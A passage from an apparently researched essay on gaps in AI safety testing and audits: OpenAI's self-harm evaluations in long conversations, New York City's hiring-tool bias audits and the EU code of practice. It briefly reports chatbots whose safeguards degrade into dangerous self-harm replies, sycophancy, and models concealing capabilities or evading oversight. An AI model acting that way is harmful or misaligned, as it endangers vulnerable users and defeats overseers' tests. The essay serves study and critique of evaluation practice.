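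The lawyers rely on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published that month, which they say also gives scores for GPT-4o. In single-prompt tests, a tester sends one harmful request and records the reply. The lawyers say that GPT-4o scored 100% on these tests in a category called "self-harm/instructions", but only 73.5% on multi-turn tests in the same category. They infer that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, and allege that the company "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

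These are allegations, and the two figures are the lawyers' reading of the card. Even if both are right, the drop of 26.5 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of length, because the two sets of tests probably differ in other ways. The multi-turn set appears to be the one OpenAI calls its Production Benchmarks. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that it deliberately built this set from difficult examples of real use, because models already scored so well on the older set that it no longer showed much progress. Some of the drop could therefore come from harder requests rather than longer conversations.

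A paired test would separate the effect of a request from the effect of the conversation before it. The tester would send a request alone, then send the same request to the same model at the end of a long conversation. If the model handled 98 of 100 requests safely when they came alone but only 80 when they came last, the requests could not explain the difference. A third version, in which each request followed an equally long conversation about homework, would show whether length is enough to weaken the safeguards or whether the earlier content matters.

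The lawyers' inference about OpenAI's testing before launch is also uncertain, since benchmark scores don't show what red-teamers may have tried by hand. Still, if the figures are right, a model that scored 100% on single prompts failed more than a quarter of a harder, multi-turn set in the same category, and someone who saw only the first score would have had no warning of this.

### What OpenAI said and how it defends itself

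On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about people who use ChatGPT in a crisis. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but break its rules many messages later. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers, separate programs that block unsafe replies, sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

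OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time" but did not say when, so this doesn't prove that it knew before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. Whether or not it knew, a reasonable search for failures would have included long conversations. Conversation is the ordinary use of a chatbot, and OpenAI already recognised self-harm as a serious risk, since it had been training its models not to give self-harm instructions since early 2023. Testing long conversations did not require it to foresee an unusual chain of events, which Cruise's staff thought they would have needed to do.

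OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described significant risk factors going back several years before he first used it. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports that the company also blamed his misuse of the platform.

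The 100 referrals are weak evidence that the safeguards worked, though they may matter a great deal to a court deciding what caused the death. Suppose a model refers a user to help 100 times and gives one dangerous reply. A tester who grades each reply separately would give the model 99%, but one who grades the whole conversation for safety would fail it.

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the case with 11 other lawsuits about ChatGPT, over the Raines' opposition, and paused all 12 until a trial judge was assigned. By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

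In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expected them to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued separately that week, and their complaints allege insufficient safety testing, among other things. The Raines' claims about testing remain unproven.

### From one reply to two hundred

Single-prompt tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare between models. But they are not enough, because a chatbot's reply depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, and a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail.

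If each turn (one message and one reply) has an independent 0.1% chance of a bad reply, the chance of 200 turns without one is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. About 18% of 200-turn conversations would therefore contain at least one bad reply.

This model would pass a suite of 300 independent single prompts without a failure about 74% of the time. To reduce the risk of failure to 1% per 200-turn conversation, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in 20,000 per turn. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 60,000 tests without a failure.

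Real conversations are unlikely to be independent in this way, and the true figure could be higher or lower than 18%. These invented cases show how much the pattern matters:

| How the chance of a bad reply behaves | Average chance per turn | Conversations of 200 turns with at least one bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 0.1% | About 18% |
| Rises steadily from 0.1% to 1% | 0.55% | About 67% |
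| Falls steadily from 0.1% to 0.01% | 0.055% | About 10% |
| Is 10% per turn in one conversation in 100 and zero in the rest | 0.1% | About 1% |

The chance could rise because the safety training degrades, as OpenAI described. It could also rise because a bad reply stays in the conversation and may influence later ones, or because a user can keep rewording a request the model has refused. The chance could instead fall, because several signs of distress in a conversation give the model more grounds for caution.

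In the last case, failures cluster in a few conversations. The average is still 0.1% of replies, as in the first case, but only 1% of conversations contain a bad reply. This is still worrying because each of those conversations contains about 20 bad replies, and the people affected may be the most vulnerable. A tester who knows only the average rate per reply can't tell the first case from the last.

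### A study with clinicians

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, measured how one model's replies changed as a user revealed more. They recruited 43 mental health clinicians and trainees in the United States to play five fictional clients. Each client made seven statements, each introducing one known risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a stressful life event. The researchers randomized the order of the statements separately for each client.

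The participants tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They rewrote each statement in their own words, sent it to the model and graded the reply before continuing. They graded 829 replies on whether each one named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited further discussion.

Almost all of the model's replies showed empathy and encouraged people to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource and only 14% invited further discussion. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the latest message disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell to 0.8% after seven turns, 16% of what it was at the start. But the odds that the model would acknowledge the risk rose by about 62% every two turns.

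Judd and colleagues regard the withdrawal as a hazard, because a person who has confided in a chatbot may take it as rejection and stop seeking help. A test that checked only for dangerous instructions would pass such a reply. It is less clear how often a chatbot should invite more discussion, since this could encourage someone to rely on the chatbot instead of on other people. The researchers leave open when a model should disengage.

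Each turn in the study added another risk factor, so the results can't show whether the model was responding to the length of the conversation or to its growing seriousness. Seven turns are also far fewer than 200. The study tested one model and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors, so its rates may not hold for ChatGPT. It is most useful to testers as evidence that a model's behaviour can change substantially within seven turns.

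### OpenAI's long-conversation results

OpenAI reported better results after its August 2025 statement. It said the self-harm intent score on its Production Benchmarks rose from 87.4% for the August version of GPT-5 to 93.3% for the October version, but cautioned that the error rates do not represent average use. According to The Decoder, the company also claimed that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

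In 2026, before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests that simulate extended conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. On self-harm, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.845, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.920 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.911. The slight decline from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 may be noise, since chance alone would often produce a gap that size even with 1,000 independent conversations per model.

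The meaning of a score like 0.911 depends on whether the tester counts conversations or replies. If 9% of conversations contain a failure, that is already serious in a test about self-harm. If 9% of replies fail, and they fail independently, about 85% of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one failure. The simulated conversations are meant to be difficult, so neither figure is the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried GPT-5.3 Instant with real users, and said it would investigate why its offline and online results differed.

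In May 2026, OpenAI described further changes to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives these improvements in how often the model responded safely:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

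OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, with the model still failing seven times in ten, or a rise from 60% to 90%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the rise could be from 40% to 90%. The figures are evidence that the changes helped on OpenAI's own difficult cases, but they don't show whether the resulting model was safe enough to release.

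### What a better test would need

A useful test needs a simulated user who responds to the model's replies. A fixed script takes less computation, but its later messages may make no sense after an unexpected reply. Developers can have another language model play the user. In a 200-turn conversation, the two models write 400 messages, and because each of the chatbot's replies has to take account of every earlier exchange, it processes earlier exchanges about 19,900 times in total. Software can reuse some of that work, but the test still takes far more computation than 200 separate prompts.

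The simulated user may also be unrealistic. A language model playing a frightened teenager may express distress more clearly than a real one would, or stop asking after one refusal. If the developer uses its own model as both user and assistant, the two may share blind spots. Testers can compare simulated conversations with real ones, but this requires access to some of the most private messages people write. They can't ethically put people at risk to check whether the simulation was accurate.

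The test also needs conversations in which the user discloses the danger gradually, so that no single message reveals it but several together do. Writing these conversations takes expertise, and the number of possible combinations of messages grows quickly. Testers have to decide at which turn the model should have recognised the risk. If they set that point too early, they will reward a chatbot that treats ordinary sadness as an emergency.

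The test suite should also include harmless conversations, to measure how often the chatbot raises false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a serious risk, and the chatbot recognises every one but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. In May 2026, OpenAI checked for a related problem, whether its changes had made everyday chats worse, and found that their quality was broadly the same.

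Someone may also mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and ask a seemingly ordinary question in another several days later. OpenAI now has a model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious concern. Testing these summaries requires linked conversations with different lengths of time between them, which multiplies the number of test cases. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, so some gaps should be longer than that period.

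Such a test has to use the whole product, because testing the model without its memory system cannot establish whether the memory works. OpenAI's summaries may also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average can hide a few serious errors, and a false summary could affect every later conversation that uses it. Keeping summaries for longer might help catch more warning signs, but OpenAI would also be storing sensitive information about people for longer.

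Clinicians are the obvious people to grade the replies, but their time is expensive. Judd and colleagues ran sessions of about 90 minutes. If each participant attended one, they graded about 13 replies an hour, including time spent writing messages. At that pace, a 200-turn conversation would take more than 15 hours. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on when to create safety summaries and how long to use them, which takes much less of their time than grading every reply.

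Clinicians also disagree with one another. Judd and colleagues measured agreement between clinicians by reanalysing data from an earlier study that used the same five criteria. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.73, but it was 0.64 on whether a reply directly recognised the risk. Even if clinicians agreed perfectly, they would be applying standards written for therapists, which may not suit a chatbot that can't visit a patient or phone a relative.

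A developer can reduce the cost by having clinicians grade a sample of the replies and a language model grade the rest. The clinicians then need to recheck some of the replies the model passed as well as those it failed. If they recheck only the failures, they will never find the dangerous replies that the model missed.

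## New York City's hiring law: an audit whose scope is fixed by statute

OpenAI chose for itself which conversations to test, but New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what an audit of an employer's automated hiring tool must measure. The auditor has to compare how often the tool favours men and women, and people of different races. The law does not require a comparison by age, so a tool that rejects every older applicant can still get perfect figures.

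The law has gaps in what auditors must test, who decides whether it applies to a particular tool, and who checks that employers have complied.

### What the law requires

The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in a Q&A, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

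An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, and it must notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability.

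The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help decide whom to hire or promote, if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets that condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The law applies to screening applicants at any stage, but not to searching a bank of résumés or inviting people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

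The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor (the company that made the tool). DCWP does not approve or license auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer is still responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

### The impact ratio

The audit comes down to two divisions:

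- selection rate = applicants the tool selects from a group ÷ all applicants in that group
- impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

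The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity and for each combination with sex, such as Asian women. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, the audit can produce up to 23 ratios in all. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

US agencies that enforce employment law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice may be harming a group. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. If a tool selected men and women at the same underlying rate of 50%, an audit of 100 men and 100 women would produce a ratio below 0.8 about 11% of the time by chance.

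Local Law 144 requires a bias audit before an employer uses a tool, but sets no threshold that the results must meet. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) confirms that employers do not have to take any specific action because of an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Local Law 144 therefore doesn't stop an employer from using a tool that does badly in its audit.

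### A perfect ratio with no older applicants

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 100 people in each group are over 55. The tool rejects everyone over 55 and selects half of the rest.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants aged 55 or under | 400 | 400 |
| Selected from these | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants over 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Selected from these | 0 | 0 |
| Selection rate for the whole group | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% |
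| Impact ratio by sex | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The same formula applied to age gives older applicants an impact ratio of zero, because the tool selects 50% of younger applicants and none of the older ones. The law does not require the auditor to calculate this ratio. The audit's arithmetic would be correct, and the employer could truthfully announce that an independent audit had found no difference between men and women.

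If a fifth of the applicants in every racial group are over 55, the ratios by race will also be 1.0. But if 30% of one group and 10% of another are over 55, the tool will select 35% of the first and 45% of the second, a ratio of 0.78. A reader would then suspect a problem with race but still not know that the tool was rejecting people for their age.

In 2023 a tutoring company settled with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law, over software alleged to reject older applicants automatically. Wright and colleagues describe this as the first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias. They distinguish it from a typical case of "disparate impact", in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group. A rule that excludes people by age is much cruder, and a tester could find it by submitting the same application twice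 with different dates of birth.

The settlement was with a federal agency, so it is not evidence that a New York audit failed. But it does make it hard to argue that rejection by age was too obscure a failure to include in the audit. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of the public comments on the city's rules, which found that industry lobbying had shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the lack of attention to age, disability and pregnancy.

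### What else the audit leaves out

Disability is harder to add to the audit than age. Disabilities differ so much that one ratio for all disabled applicants could hide a tool's failure on nearly everyone with a speech impairment. Many applicants also will not want to disclose a disability to a prospective employer. An auditor would probably have to test the tool directly, for example by checking how it handles a recording of someone who stammers.

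The audit also does not test whether the tool can identify people who would be good at the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, considers this the central question for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026). A tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would be useless, yet its impact ratios would be close to 1.0 in any large sample. A low ratio also doesn't show whether the tool measures something the job requires.

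Each audit covers one tool in isolation, but an applicant may go through several tools and human interviews. Suppose an employer uses three tools in sequence, and each has an impact ratio of 0.85 for the same group. Each ratio is above four-fifths, but if the group fares equally badly at each stage, its ratio for the whole process is 0.85³, or about 0.61. Audits can also miss exclusion that happens before anyone applies, because tools that invite people to apply are exempt. If such a tool never contacts older workers, they will not appear among the applicants the auditor counts.

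### The case for a narrow test

It makes sense to require a simple calculation, because an auditor can do it without access to the vendor's code and anyone with the same counts can check the result. A vaguer duty to "assess the tool for bias" would let each employer pick whichever measure made its tool look best. Gerchick and colleagues describe a version of this danger called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models that give more favorable results.

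The calculation also uses real people's outcomes. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment from a research institute, describes the law as making employers account for how their tools behave toward "the actual population of job seekers". CrowdStrike's test data could not trigger the fault in its software, and benchmark prompts may not resemble what users type. An audit of an employer's own past applicants avoids this mismatch between test data and real use. Because the auditor compares outcomes, the audit can also reveal a disparity whose cause nobody predicted.

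These are strong arguments for using the impact ratio, but they don't justify applying it only to sex and race. The ratio for age is just as easy to calculate once the employer has the applicants' ages. Some applicants would rather not give a date of birth, and DCWP does not let auditors infer missing demographic data. But the law already relies on applicants to volunteer their race and sex.

DCWP calls its requirements a minimum, so an auditor can add age or anything else, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported only the categories the law requires. An employer can comply by doing the minimum, whereas if it pays for extra tests, it has to publish any unfavorable results or explain why it left them out.

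### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and type of job. They extracted the figures, checked them by hand against the originals and recorded what was missing.

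In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues covered 13 different reports and found that 96% of the 386 ratios in them were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. If each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 of them has about a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

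Missing data made many of the figures hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it did not know the race or sex of most. Auditors must report the number of these applicants but leave them out of the ratios.

Suppose an audit covers 100 men, 100 women and 50 people of unknown sex. The tool selects 50 of the men and 45 of the women, so the published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 50 unknown applicants were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and their ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the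 same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 10,000 applicants could omit a group of 199 people. Auditors often left Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants out of the results under this rule.

The law also allows several employers to combine their data, even if they use the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. Suppose one employer has 9,000 applicants, half of them women, and the tool selects half of each sex. A second employer has 1,000 applicants, also half women, and the tool selects 50% of the men and 25% of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5 at the second employer but 0.95 in the combined data, and both employers can publish the combined figure. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in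 an audit came from the employer that posted the audit.

For tools that give scores, comparing how often each group scores above the median can miss a disparity in the decision that matters. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, it interviews 2% of the women and 18% of the men, a ratio of 0.11.

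When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Such scores tend to be similar across groups and provide no information about the tool. Another audit used test data that produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups.

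Companies still made broad claims about these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law doesn't require auditors to pass or fail a tool, so those who do can set their own standard.

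### Employers decide whether the law applies

An employer that concludes its tool is not covered does not have to tell anyone. Consumer Reports' *New Research* criticizes the law for essentially letting companies determine whether it covers them.

Whether the law requires an audit can depend on how an employer uses a tool. Suppose two employers use identical software. One gives its score 40% of the weight in a decision and 30% each to an interview and a writing test. The score counts for more than any other factor, so the employer needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and writing test 35% each, so it probably does not need one. An outsider would have no way of knowing these weights, and an employer could change them to avoid the law.

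Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers complied. About five months after enforcement began, they had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures show what employers had posted, not how many had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might be violating the law, but it might also not use an automated tool, have decided that its tool was exempt, or have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer is complying.

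The low number is still suspicious given how common such software is. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and cite an industry report that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all of that software scores or screens people, so this comparison can't show how many companies are evading the law either.

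Employers have a financial reason to conclude that they are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with poor results could help someone bring one. Wright and colleagues suggest that this incentive may also explain why the ratios they saw were so good. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited privately and half get poor results. If 25 of the 50 with good results publish them but only five of the other 50 do, 83% of the published audits will show good results.

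Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. That removes the risk of a biased tool but does not necessarily make hiring fairer, because people who review applications by hand can also be biased, and no law requires employers to disclose that bias.

### Who checks

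DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025 its commissioner told a city council committee that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when the city passed it, and was taking an "education-first approach".

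A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. Applicants who weren't told about a tool have little reason to suspect that it rejected them, and even those who receive a notice can't tell whether the audit was sound.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

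DCWP had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. DLA Piper adds that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

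The 17 violations are only potential, and several may belong to the same company. But the state auditors had no better access to the published audits than DCWP did, so the difference probably reflects how closely each looked.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits under the law, explain that all 32 companies in DCWP's review had already published audits, and that DCWP got their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore covered only employers that had accepted that the law applied to them, and could not show how many others should have published an audit but had not.

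Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency could look for violations proactively and rarely did. DCWP can read what employers post on their websites, as it did for the 32 companies. Finding out how an employer weighs a tool's score is harder, because that information is not public.

Even a perfect review of the 32 audits would not have revealed that a tool rejected older applicants, because the state auditors were checking compliance with the law, and the law does not require a ratio for age. New York has no equivalent of the scope audits that some researchers propose for frontier AI, in which an outsider checks whether the tests covered the right failures.

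### What changed in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it still accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, seek technical help from the city's technology office, and review the content of bias audits more closely. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could help it judge whether an employer was right to call a tool exempt.

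But DCWP declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the state auditors had found. An employer that uses a covered tool and posts nothing may therefore still escape notice unless an applicant works out what has happened.

Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division that can support complex investigations. Levine's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's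 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

The required tests have stayed the same. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the 2023 rule and showed no amendment. It lists three grounds for a complaint: the employer had no audit done, did not post a summary, or did not give notice. None of these grounds covers an applicant's complaint that the audit measured the wrong thing. DCWP sends complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

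The New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. The study might produce evidence for a broader audit, but the law does not change what private employers have to test.

Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the rules on disparate impact, which allow workers to challenge a hiring practice for its unequal effects. An impact ratio measures those effects, so a poor ratio may now be less likely to lead to federal action.

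In Illinois, by contrast, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on any protected class (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The state also bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected class. It prescribes no audit, so employers can't rely on a short official list and have to work out which tests would reveal a violation, but applicants also get no published figures to examine.

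Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose their use of such tools but not to audit them. Courts may consider evidence of bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. That could give employers a reason to test for more kinds of bias than New York requires, since an audit that covers only sex and race will be little help to an employer accused of rejecting older applicants.

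## The EU code for advanced AI models and what public benchmarks cover

New York's law specifies what a bias audit must measure and does not require anyone to test for anything else. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI models requires developers to test for four named risks and then look for others. Developers choose most of the tests themselves, and the best-known public benchmarks would give them very little information about those risks.

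The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that the most advanced models' abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Because the duties are broad, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to meet them. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

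### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text, includes the appendices that do most to set the scope of the tests. They name four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident easier to cause or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
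- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory can't omit any of these risks because it considers its model harmless. For each risk, it must describe scenarios in which the harm occurs, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It must also define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what the model can do, and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not release the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

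Tests for these four risks can therefore block a launch, but each company sets its own threshold. The company must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model.

### The search for other risks

Signatories must also look for systemic risks that are not on the list, across five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider past incidents and near misses, what they have learned from monitoring similar models, and information from the AI Office. The Code suggests further sources, including expert interviews and surveys of people affected by models.

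To guide the search, an appendix lists 14 capabilities (things a model can do), such as hacking or evading human oversight, and 10 propensities (things it tends to do), such as making up facts or colluding with other models. It also lists 13 other factors, such as access to tools and the number of users. The Code treats all of them as possible sources of risk but does not require a separate test for each.

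The signatory then decides which of the risks it has found are systemic, and a serious danger can be excluded at this step. Under the Code, one essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. This could exclude sycophancy like GPT-4o's in April 2025. That behavior fits the definition of harmful manipulation poorly, because nobody was using the model strategically to change people's beliefs. The Code does list public mental health as an example of a risk to consider, so a careful signatory would probably include sycophancy in its initial list of risks. But much weaker models can also flatter people, so the signatory could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and stop assessing it.

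This filter is defensible. The Code's drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they wrote the chapter for dangers that first appear in the most advanced models. If signatories had to treat every harm a chatbot might cause as systemic, they would have less time for the catastrophic ones.

The AI Office has some chance of noticing a bad omission. Before release, the signatory must send the office a report that describes how it identified risks, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The code does not explicitly require the report to list risks the signatory considered and rejected, but the signatory must record its key decisions and provide them on request. The public may see much less, because signatories must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic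 risk.

### How good the tests must be

CrowdStrike's tests ran correctly, but on data that could not trigger the fault. The Code addresses this kind of problem by requiring external validity, meaning that test results should reliably indicate how the model behaves outside the test. A signatory can demonstrate this by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from actual use. Tests also need internal validity, which can involve using large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results.

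Testers have to make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do. They must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it, and give it the kinds of tools it will have in use. Otherwise a model might fail a hacking test only because it had no way to run a program. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and testing methods.

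Signatories must include open-ended testing, which aims to find unexpected behaviour. This is the Code's testing requirement most likely to reveal a failure that nobody listed, but it applies to each risk the signatory has already identified. For example, testers looking for unexpected ways a model could help a hacker may never have an ordinary conversation with it about medication.

### Outside evaluators and two exemptions

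Qualified outsiders must test the model as well. They must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time. They test for the risks that the company has identified, but the Code does not ask them to judge whether those are the right ones.

A company may go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot find qualified ones. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

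A company is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The company must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur, or know of any difference in the model's tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. An earlier model that was on the market before the Code came out need not have gone through the Code's full assessment, provided the company has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

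This exemption saves effort on models that add little risk, but it depends on what the company knows. If an update made a model more deceptive and the company had no test for deception, as OpenAI had none for sycophancy in April 2025, it could truthfully report that it knew of no difference. A company with better tests would know about more differences and find the exemption harder to claim.

Unless the same exemption applies, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators might find a failure that the company's own tests missed, but the public will already be using the model by then.

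### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

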